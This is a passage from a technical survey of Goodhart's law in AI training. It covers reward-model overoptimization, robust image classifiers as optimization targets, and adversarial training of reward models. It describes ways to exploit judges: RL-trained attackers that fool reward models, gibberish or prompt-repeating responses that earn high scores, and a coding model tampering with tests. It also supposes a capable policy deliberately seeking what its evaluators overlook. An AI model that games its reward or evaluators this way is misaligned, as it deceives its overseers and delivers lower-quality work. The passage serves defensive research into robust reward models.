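| 100 | over 99.9 | 73 | 51 |

A good output needs one point less noise to pass the threshold than a worthless one. With normal noise, that point becomes a growing advantage as the threshold rises. With power-law noise, an error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 99, so good outputs have hardly any advantage at a high threshold. As the threshold rises in this case, the average value of the outputs that pass increases at first and then falls back to where it started.

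El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They proved that the average value rises to a plateau with exponential noise, which they call weak Goodhart, and rises but then falls with power-law noise, which they call strong Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the average value of outputs above a proxy-score threshold returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. This holds if the error is independent of the value and has a heavy tail, and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail.

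The decline can begin early. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, or roughly best-of-7. But the rule assumes that values have an upper limit. In one of their examples, values also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, and the decline started only at around the top one in four million, whereas the rule would put it at about one in 256. If the values have the thicker tail, the proxy remains an excellent guide.

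Errors that depend on the true value can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a proxy whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have thicker tails for worse outputs. Selecting for this proxy eventually makes the average value infinitely bad. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors occur mainly in low-value outputs, and selection drives the value to its minimum. The value falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the remaining value to about a quarter for one setting of the tail, and to a sixteenth for a lighter one. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which outputs have large errors as well as how large the errors can get.

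### High scores at a low KL divergence

To prove that a KL penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold and make scores above it slightly more common, leaving everything else almost unchanged.

Suppose that the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time has an average score about 15 points higher, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by about the same amount, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. A policy can achieve any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero if the threshold is high enough.

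The true value does not rise with the score. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has nearly the same average true value as the starting policy. But when true value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that training would increase both the score and the KL divergence. Best-of-n is also less exposed, because it can make an output at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. But this bound limits only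 the score, so selection can still favor errors over value, as in the table above.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token strings and, with the larger reward model, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Scores for the written texts were approximately normally distributed. The larger model's results for random strings were ambiguous.

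They also attacked the larger model by searching for high-scoring strings. The best string was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, for an increase in average reward of less than 0.03. Exploiting rare strings was therefore a poor strategy against this model. But the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

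If the largest errors are judge errors, global robustness removes them, because no output can then score far above the evaluators' verdict. This is a good argument for the robustness view. An easier remedy is to cap the score, which also prevents rare, enormous scores from raising the average. Capping has a drawback when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

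Neither remedy limits the harm that evaluators can miss. A scale from 1 to 10 caps the rating, but an answer that earns a 10 could still contain disastrous advice. H − V is then very large because V is very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly argue that when the measure has no extreme values, the upper tail of its error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. How much this matters depends on whether disastrous answers are more common among those the evaluators rate highly.

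### Leaving the range of ordinary outputs

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails cannot easily explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on an output's true value, because outputs that trigger the proxy's mistakes may also have features people dislike. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an essay on the same results, the writers say they assumed that error and value were independent in order to study the regressional form by itself. Without that assumption, the extremal form can also occur.

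Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which the extremal form arises. Sometimes the proxy is a simplification that works only over a limited range. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this is true in its training data, but it stops being true beyond a certain length. In other cases, the relation between the proxy and the goal itself changes. Wind speed, for instance, rises with height near the ground but follows a different pattern above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to errors of interpolation and the extremal form to errors of extrapolation, which are harder to anticipate.

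An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has only three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks A above B correctly, and C is rare, so the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88. A single sample has an average acceptability of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.84, because a set of four samples usually includes A and rarely includes C. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because most sets of 100 include C. No error in this example is large, and the error distribution has no heavy tail. The average falls at best-of-100 because the proxy overrates C, which ordinary use almost never produces.

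El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a much greater loss in a simulated recommender system. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored each with a measure that underestimated how far recommendations change a user's preferences. The measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The best algorithm had a true score of 56,539, but the one the measure ranked highest had a true score of only 986. The simulation is very simple, and they offer it more as a warning than as evidence about real recommenders.

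Gao and colleagues expect the extremal form to be the main cause of the decline in their curves. That decline is entirely due to judge error, so a globally robust proxy would remove it by matching the gold model on unusual outputs too.

Outside such experiments, the relation between H and V can also break down. Evaluators may judge short proofs reliably but rate a 400-step proof by how plausible it looks. This problem stays hidden while the policy writes only short proofs. Once the policy writes long ones, a judge with J = H repeats the evaluators' mistake. Omitting an attribute can have the same effect, since the omission may do no harm until optimization starts to reduce that attribute. A strange output can also correctly receive an extreme score. For example, even an exact classifier may be most confident about an atypical image.

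Because adversarial training needs correct labels, it can fix the scoring of overlong answers but not of the long proof.

### Raising a sign of quality

The causal form depends on how an optimizer raises the score. Gao and colleagues give an example in which informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Suppose length equals informativeness plus independent noise, each with variance 1. Choosing the longest of 1,000 answers gives a length of 4.6 and an informativeness of 2.3, as in the calculation for noise above. A policy that reaches the same length by adding filler gains no informativeness.

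Best-of-n should be less vulnerable to the causal form of Goodhart's law than reinforcement learning, because it only selects among existing answers, which preserves the link between length and informativeness. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to add filler, which breaks that link.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions of such an intervention. In the first, a teacher drills students in general test-taking skills, a shared cause of two test scores, so one score becomes a worse guide to the other. In the second, someone changes a step between the goal and the metric. In the third, someone changes the metric directly, as when a teacher changes grades.

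Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change their behavior in response to a decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between the rule's designer and the person being classified, and looks for rules that stay accurate despite gaming. But not every response is gaming. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) notes that a student may raise a test score by studying and learning the subject.

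Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction precise. They measure the improvement that a rule encourages as

average quality after people respond to the rule − average quality before.

A selection rule encourages improvement if responding to it raises the quality the rule is meant to select for, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For example, a software company might favor applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who respond to the rule become better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute, applicants learn nothing from the extra contributions. Records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

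Miller and colleagues proved that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. Experiments can establish this, but observational data generally cannot. Comparisons between outputs are limited in much the same way, since they may show that people prefer longer answers without showing that lengthening an answer makes it better. Training on pairs that differ mainly in one quality, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, is closer to an experiment.

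A judge with J = H stops the padding if evaluators recognize it as padding. It does not help when the evaluators themselves rely on a sign of quality. If they trust answers with many citations because accurate writers usually cite sources, a policy can learn to add citations without becoming more accurate. Evaluators could prevent this by checking every citation, but that would change H, and the judge would need to learn from new verdicts.

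Robustness can still turn gaming into improvement. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a rule rewards only a symptom of quality, but people who respond to it improve because changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. Passing a test is similarly a symptom of a correct program. Training rewards tampering with the test if a coding model can do it easily, but if the judge reliably detects tampering, writing a correct program may become the easiest way to pass, even though the test is still an imperfect measure.

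However, a judge should not resist every attempt to raise the score it gives. Miller and colleagues note that classifiers designed to prevent gaming can be too conservative when their designers do not distinguish gaming from improvement.

### Other agents with their own goals

Despite the similar name, Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law is different from the problem of adversarial examples. It requires another agent with goals of its own, and it can occur even when the metric has no errors. A simple search with no goals of its own can find an adversarial example.

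The cobra effect is a well-known example of Goodhart's law that a perfectly robust proxy would not prevent. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. An inspector who identified every dead cobra correctly would have stopped people from handing in fakes, but the scheme would still have failed because people could breed real cobras for the reward, and the authorities wanted fewer live ones.

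An agent can also exploit a metric without receiving any reward from the people who use it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent knows which metric a regulator will use and influences the available options in advance so that the metric errs in the agent's favor. The regulator then chooses the highest-scoring option and unknowingly serves the agent. For example, a company might fill the web with persuasive but misleading reviews of its product. If an AI assistant draws on those reviews, a judge that scores answers as its evaluators would will favor the answers they find most convincing, which may be the ones that recommend the product.

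Most exploitation of judges during training does not require adversarial Goodhart. An ordinary training algorithm that finds gibberish with a high score has no goal that conflicts with the developers', so the failure is usually extremal or causal. Gao and colleagues thought that the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could do so. A capable policy with its own goals would count as another agent. It could look for what its evaluators overlook, and J = H would not prevent that.

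The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, overlaps with the other three because agents exploit a proxy by amplifying noise, producing extreme cases or changing causes. Its main practical effect is to make these failures harder to predict. An agent that gains from finding an error is likely to find it, even if random sampling almost never would.

### The forms against the four standards

The table assumes that good outputs still score well and that τ is small enough to ignore.

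| Form | Local robustness | Global robustness | Reachable robustness | Value robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, light tails | Remains: similar outputs can share the same error. | Shrinks: the judge adds no overrating, but evaluators' errors still affect the choice. | Shrinks in the same way for every output that the optimizer can find. | Gone: no output can win because of an error in its favor. |
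| Regressional, heavy tails | Remains: a hugely overrated output far from ordinary text keeps its score. | Remains only if evaluators greatly overrate some outputs, for instance by missing severe harm. | As for global robustness, but the judge's own extreme errors return if the optimizer gets beyond R. | Gone: no output scores far above its worth. |
| Extremal | Remains: unusual outputs are not small variations on ordinary ones. | Remains where evaluators' verdicts stop tracking value, as with a proof too long to check. | As for global robustness, and a stronger optimizer may also reach outputs that the judge overrates. | Gone: the limit on overrating holds for unusual outputs too. |
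| Causal | Mostly remains: a little padding earns little, but a complete rewrite can still exploit a sign of quality. | Gone where evaluators recognize the imitation, but remains where they rely on the same sign. | As for global robustness, for every sign that the policy can learn to imitate. | Gone for a single output, but may return if an output's worth depends on how often the policy produces it. |
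| Adversarial | Remains: other agents can make large changes. | Remains: agents can mislead the evaluators or, as with the cobras, satisfy a badly chosen request. | Remains, and may worsen: other agents can supply outputs that the optimizer would not have found. | Mostly gone: agents can still choose among equally good outputs the ones that suit them. |

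## What optimizing against a robust image classifier produces

Maximizing an ordinary image classifier's confidence tends to produce static or abstract patterns. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) found that the same procedure produces recognizable objects when the classifier is robust. The paper's images are the best visual evidence for the view that a judge's vulnerability causes proxy overoptimization.

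### From a class score to a picture

Santurkar and colleagues' method for generating an image of a chosen class has three steps:

1. Train a robust classifier. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and let the attacker in adversarial training move each ImageNet photograph by a distance of up to 3. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.
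2. Draw a random starting image. For each class, they calculated the average photograph and how its pixels vary together, then drew an image from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance. Such an image has plausible colors but no clear object.
3. Raise the class score. They computed how each pixel affects the loss for the chosen class and moved all the pixels a small step in the direction that reduces it. They did this 60 times, pulling the image back whenever it moved more than 40 from its starting point.

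With x₀ as the starting image, y as the chosen class and L as the loss, the result is

x = the image x′ that minimizes L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ 40.

This is the attack used in adversarial training, except that it pushes the image toward a chosen class instead of away from the correct one. With a robust classifier, it produced varied, recognizable objects, even in randomly selected samples. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so accuracy on ordinary inputs was again a poor predictor of how a judge behaves under optimization.

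Optimization could move the images 13 times further than the attacks used in training could. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. Santurkar and colleagues also allowed 500 steps and a distance of 300 with a classifier for nine broad groups of animals, and the results still resembled the target class. Robustness to small changes can therefore help even when the changes are much larger.

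The researchers used the same procedure for several other tasks by changing the starting image or adding a constraint. To fill in a missing patch, they raised the class score while penalizing changes to the rest of the image. To turn a horse into a zebra, they started from a photograph of a horse and used a classifier trained on those two animals. They also turned rough sketches into more realistic pictures and sharpened low-resolution photographs. The sharpened images looked much crisper than those from bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images, but scored only slightly higher on a pixel-by-pixel measure of accuracy (21.53 against 21.30 decibels).

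An ordinary classifier gives much worse results. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) compared a robust and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, using each to change the same photographs in seven steps towards a target class. The ordinary classifier's images contained more noise and looked less like the target. Earlier researchers had needed hand-made or learned penalties to keep images generated from ordinary classifiers recognizable.

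Santurkar and colleagues also compared their images with those of the leading generative models of the time, using two measures based on a separate network called Inception. The Inception Score is high when that network labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how much the network's internal features differ between generated and real images, so lower is better.

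| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's samples scored better than BigGAN's on Inception Score but far worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", so images optimized for one classifier's confidence often receive high confidence from another, whether or not they look like photographs. This mild overoptimization occurred even though the classifier was robust.

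### Why the changes become recognizable

The gradient of a classifier's score for a class shows how changing each pixel would change the score. Researchers call the gradient perceptually aligned if changing an image in its direction adds features that people associate with the class.

A simplified example shows why adversarial training encourages this. Suppose cats and dogs differ by 10 units in a visible shape and by half a unit in a faint pixel pattern. An ordinary classifier can use either difference to predict the label. An attacker who can move an image by 3 units can easily reverse the pattern but cover less than a third of the difference in shape. Training on such attacks therefore makes the classifier rely on the shape, so raising its score means changing the shape.

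As a further reason, Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that an ordinary classifier's gradients can take arbitrary forms without affecting its loss or accuracy, so ordinary training does little to make them meaningful. In adversarial training, the gradients do affect the loss, because the attack follows them and the loss is computed on the image it produces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally have gradients with more recognizable structure, which may also help attackers reconstruct the networks' private training data.

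A robust classifier can still rely on a large, visible feature that only correlates with the class. One of Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifiers for horses and zebras seemed to associate horses with blue sky, so using it to turn zebras into horses did not work as intended. Adversarial training did not correct this, because small changes to a photograph cannot remove the sky. A reward model that favors long answers likewise relies on a feature that only correlates with quality.

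### What realistic images needed

Robust classifiers can produce recognizable images, but they have usually needed help to produce realistic ones. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) edits a single photograph, for instance by moving an object or changing its shape. The researchers found that strongly robust classifiers tend to neglect fine edges and details, so they trained theirs against attacks limited to a distance of 0.05, one-sixtieth of that used for the 2019 ImageNet classifier. Their method also penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels and keeps the statistics of the classifier's internal features close to those of the original photograph. A second network learns to tell patches of the new image from patches of the original, which pushes the new image towards realistic textures, and a third controls the object's outline.

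Kawar and colleagues relied mainly on a diffusion model to generate images, which it does by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. At each step, they added the gradient of a robust classifier's log-probability for the desired class. Because the classifier had to work on partly denoised images, they trained it on noisy photographs with adversarial perturbations. The table compares their results with those of the same diffusion model when unguided and when guided by an ordinary classifier. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

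| Measure | No classifier | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Almost all of the improvement in FID came from using a classifier at all. Making the classifier robust added little and made the images less varied. In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the robust classifier's image 40.4% of the time and the ordinary classifier's 32.4% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. The gap may be small because the diffusion model already keeps its images close to real ones, which limits how much an ordinary classifier can degrade them. The ordinary classifier was also trained on noisy images, which makes gradients somewhat more recognizable.

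Researchers still combine robust networks with generators in this way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adds adversarial training to the classifier that guides a flow model, a related type of generator. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), robust networks measure how different two images look, while a separate generator keeps the images realistic.

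In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) made images without a generator by starting with random pixels and taking 50 steps to raise CLIP's score for a caption. CLIP is a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, so it is more like a judge of open-ended outputs than a classifier with a fixed list of classes. When CLIP was only adversarially trained, the images had an FID of 82.0. Optimizing many altered views of each image at once improved this to 47.6.

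They then added a second training objective, an energy loss. They repeatedly generated images by raising CLIP's score and trained CLIP to score these images below real photographs with the same captions. This reduced the FID to 26.7 without the altered views, and a model about four times larger reached 23.4. The best dedicated generator in their comparison had an FID of 9.1.

The energy loss was necessary because the adversarial training attacked real images to lower their scores, which trained CLIP not to underrate good images after small changes. An optimizer exploits the opposite error, overrating bad images, and the energy loss corrects it. The energy loss resembles Nguyen and colleagues' retraining on fooling images and Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model, and none of the three needs new human labels.

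*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) describes a similar division. In its analysis, adversarial training brought a network's scores for real and attacked images closer together, while energy-based training did the same for real and generated images. The paper combines the two approaches.

The energy loss also made CLIP a more reliable judge. Ganz and Elad used ordinary CLIP and their own version to score edited photographs and random noise, then attacked both models with small pixel changes. The attack lowered ordinary CLIP's average score for the edited photographs from 0.30 to 0.21 and raised its score for noise from 0.20 to 0.30, so noise scored higher than the photographs. With their version, the score for the photographs fell only from 0.202 to 0.195, and the score for noise rose only from 0.091 to 0.096. But images that matched their captions better were not always more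 realistic. Another CLIP model scored images from the adversarially trained CLIP with altered views as better caption matches than those from the energy-trained model of the same size, even though their FID was much worse.

### Why a perfect classifier is not enough

A classifier's confidence would be the wrong thing to maximize even if the classifier made no errors. Suppose that an image has only one feature, x, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. In class A, x is normally distributed around −1 with a variance of 1. In class B, it is normally distributed around +1 with the same variance. By Bayes' rule, the exact log-odds that an image belongs to B are

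log [P(B|x) / P(A|x)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

The log-odds increase without limit as x increases, whereas images in class B become rarer on either side of x = 1:

| x | Correct confidence in B | Frequency in B, relative to x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 88% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000000000000003 |

The classifier's confidence is correct at every point, even where it is extreme, unlike the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues studied. If an image with x = 10 belongs to either class, it almost certainly belongs to B. But an optimizer that maximizes this confidence moves away from typical members of B indefinitely.

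The missing term is realism. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, use networks that learn the probability of an image and its label together, which splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first part is confidence in the class, and the second measures how common such an image is. In the example, their sum for class B is a constant minus (x − 1)²/2, so an optimizer that maximizes the sum stops at x = 1, the most typical image in the class.

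Santurkar and colleagues' starting images and distance limit served as a rough substitute for the second part. If the optimizer in the example starts from a random member of B and can raise x by at most 1, it ends at x = 2 on average, which is still a fairly ordinary value. A KL penalty restrains a language model in a similar way. Santurkar and colleagues' results therefore show the benefit of a robust judge combined with limited optimization.

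Real robust classifiers also seem to confidently classify many images unlike photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) took the images that networks confidently assign to a class and compared the main ways these images vary with the main ways natural images vary. The overlap was no greater than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones.

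### Comparing robust networks with people

On some tests, adversarial training brings a network closer to human perception. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) compares CLIP models with human judgments about which of two images looks more like a third. One version of CLIP agreed with people 87.2% of the time. After adversarial training on ImageNet, it agreed 92.3% of the time, without being trained on such judgments. When the researchers attacked the third image, agreement fell to 0% for the ordinary version and 81.9% for the robust one. On a second set of judgments, the robust version's agreement fell from 74.1% to 26.8% under attack. Adversarial training also made CLIP less accurate at ordinary classification.

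Croce and colleagues then started with a grey image and raised its CLIP score for a caption. Ordinary CLIP mostly produced noise, while the robust version produced recognizable versions of famous paintings and people. They also tried to reconstruct photographs from the 640 numbers CLIP uses to represent each one. The robust version recovered the objects, colors and even some small text. These reconstructions were more realistic than the images made from captions.

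A stricter test is whether a network ignores changes that people notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural image did. From that layer on, the network processes the resulting image, called a model metamer, almost identically to the natural one, and it gives both the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognize the same kind of object in both images.

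People usually could not recognize metamers made by matching activity in the late layers of ordinary networks. Many looked like noise, and when people sorted them into 16 categories, their accuracy was close to chance. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognize, but never as easy as natural images. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not make metamers easier to recognize. The results were similar for networks that recognize spoken words.

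Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers easier to recognize. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Networks with similar robustness could also differ greatly in how recognizable their metamers were. A robust network can still be too invariant, in Jacobsen and colleagues' sense. Other networks usually failed to recognize an ordinary network's metamers too, so much of what an ordinary network ignores is specific to that network.

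Gaziv and colleagues tested whether images optimized against a network would also change what people see. They altered photographs of animals to make a network choose a different one of nine categories, then showed each image to people for a fifth of a second. They limited each change to a distance of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Neither random changes of this size nor changes optimized against an ordinary network had much effect on what people saw.

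When changes were optimized against a robust network just to move an image away from its original category, people stopped reporting that category about 90% of the time. When the aim was a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in photographs of the new category, within the same limit, had no such effect. However, it typically took about twice as large a change to disrupt people's answers as much as the network's. *L-WISE* (2024) found that the same kind of optimization can also make an image easier for people to recognize, when it raises a robust network's score for the image's true category.

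Gaziv and colleagues' result suggests that a judge closer to human perception may also make human errors. If the correct label is the animal in the original photograph, people and the network often make the same mistake, so comparing their answers would not reveal it. But some of these answers may be right, because if a photograph of a dog has come to look like a bird, "bird" may now be the better label, just as Tramèr and colleagues' edited digits had become other digits. People also saw the images only briefly. Extending the viewing time to 0.8 seconds made little difference, but that is still too short for careful inspection.

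These experiments support the idea that making a text judge robust can lead an optimizer to add real features instead of meaningless ones. But long answers are much harder to label than pictures of animals, so success on images does not show that adversarial training would work as well for reward models.

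## What adversarially trained reward models achieve in training

Adversarial training of a reward model requires an attack that produces bad text with a high score, and a way to tell that the text is bad. Training an image classifier on slightly altered photographs doesn't have the second requirement, because each photograph keeps its original label. Since 2024, several teams have found ways around this labelling problem, and most then optimized a policy against the resulting reward model.

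### A policy trained to attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model in place of a human labeller. Their method, Adv-RM, has five steps:

1. Take the reward model to be attacked, R₁, and another reward model, R₂, which may differ only in the order in which it saw its training data. Rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
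2. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low.
3. Keep the responses that R₁ scores above the starting model's average and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, by more than 1.96 standard deviations above the usual level.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and label the ordinary response as the better one.
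5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, retrain R₁ from scratch and attack it again.

The attacking policy's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's responses to that prompt, and C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ earns 21, while one that scores 3 on R₁ and 1 on R₂ earns −7. The attacker therefore needs to score only slightly above average on R₁, and gains most by writing text that R₂ scores very low. With equal weights, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold T(x) it fell to zero.

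An attack meets the standard criterion for success if the target prefers one response to another and a trusted reference prefers the opposite. Experiments with a gold reward model also used a strict criterion, because two similar responses can meet the standard one by chance. The strict criterion requires the target to score the response above the starting model's average while the gold model scores it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. On 128 new prompts, Adv-RM met both criteria every time. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, met the standard criterion 19% of the time and never met the strict one.

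The team then attacked three leading reward models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that met the standard criterion, as judged by human annotators and two language models. The last column gives the human annotators' judgment of a policy simply trained against a reward model for three times the optimal duration.

| Reward model | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, people |
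|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 |

Each model wrongly gave high scores to a different kind of text: the Skywork model to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

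In training, Adv-RM treats every response that passes its filter as worse than the ordinary response it is paired with. Human annotators checked only a sample of the attacks. On the two Nemotron models, they disagreed or saw no clear difference for roughly a fifth of the pairs. Labels this noisy would teach a reward model to reject some unusual but acceptable answers.

### Longer training, little higher quality

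The team stopped retraining after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. They then trained policies against the retrained reward models. With reward models trained on real human comparisons, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. With a gold model as the reference, the policy declined little and did not drift towards longer answers. It did at least as well as policies trained on the average score of several reward models, with or without a penalty for disagreement among them.

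However, the best quality reached at any point in the gold-model experiments rose only slightly. A developer who stopped ordinary training at exactly the right step would get nearly as good a policy and save most of the compute. Ordinary training took 224 hours of GPU time, while Adv-RM with two rounds took 672. The extra compute mainly gives developers a wide margin for error in deciding when to stop, which is useful because developers without a gold model cannot see when quality peaks.

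Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell when the team added more, which they attribute to the attacks being too similar. Adversarial training barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (from 83.3% to 84.0%), although the original and adversarially trained models behaved very differently under optimization.

Adv-RM also cannot find an error that R₁ and R₂ share, because it produces no disagreement between them. Two models trained on the same comparisons probably share any consistent preference in those comparisons, such as a preference for confident answers.

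### Overtrained policies make poor attackers

Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policies are the most informative comparison for the wider dispute. If overoptimization is an accidental adversarial attack, a policy trained far past its peak should produce many successful attacks. In the gold-model experiments, quality peaked at about 50 steps, and the team collected responses after 150 steps. Only 1% to 3% met the strict criterion for a successful attack. Many of the responses were good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting, and were not necessarily worse than the starting model's.

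A low attack rate is compatible with serious overoptimization, partly because the two are measured against different baselines. Overoptimization is a decline from peak quality, while a response counts as an attack only if it is worse than what the starting model writes. Suppose that quality starts at 0, rises to 2 and falls back to 1. The policy has lost half of what it gained, but most of its answers are still better than the starting model's, so few of them count as attacks.

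Still, the result suggests that the two problems differ quite a bit in practice, at least in training runs of this length. The attacker is rewarded for writing something terrible. An ordinary policy has no such incentive and can do well with a mild habit that slightly raises the score of every answer. Adv-RM finds bad text by looking for disagreement between two reward models, which also works only for gross failures. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary responses, so it was almost no help in telling which of two normal-looking answers was better.

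Yet retraining on gross failures did postpone the decline, so the two kinds of error must be related. Adversarial training may remove the errors that a policy would have exploited later in a longer run, while leaving many of the milder ones. This would explain why training lasted longer but peak quality hardly changed. If so, a reward model's attack success rate is a weak predictor of how much quality a policy will lose when trained against it. The relation probably depends on the judge. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's process reward model was writing empty answers within 100 steps, although that reward model had resisted a direct search for adversarial tokens.

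### Training against edits and insertions

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, solved the labelling problem with a simple rule. Damaging a response, or inserting something irrelevant into it, should never raise its score. For an original response y and an altered version y′, they added to the usual loss a penalty proportional to

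max(0, J(y′) − J(y))²,

which is zero unless the altered version scores higher. They applied it to three kinds of alteration: crude edits (typos and deleted, repeated or swapped words), token swaps chosen with the help of the model's gradients, and inserted sentences. A fourth method, PGD, is closer to adversarial training for images. It shifts the numbers that represent each token in whatever direction most increases the loss, and trains the model to keep its correct preference. A fifth trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores. The combined method uses all of these except paraphrasing.

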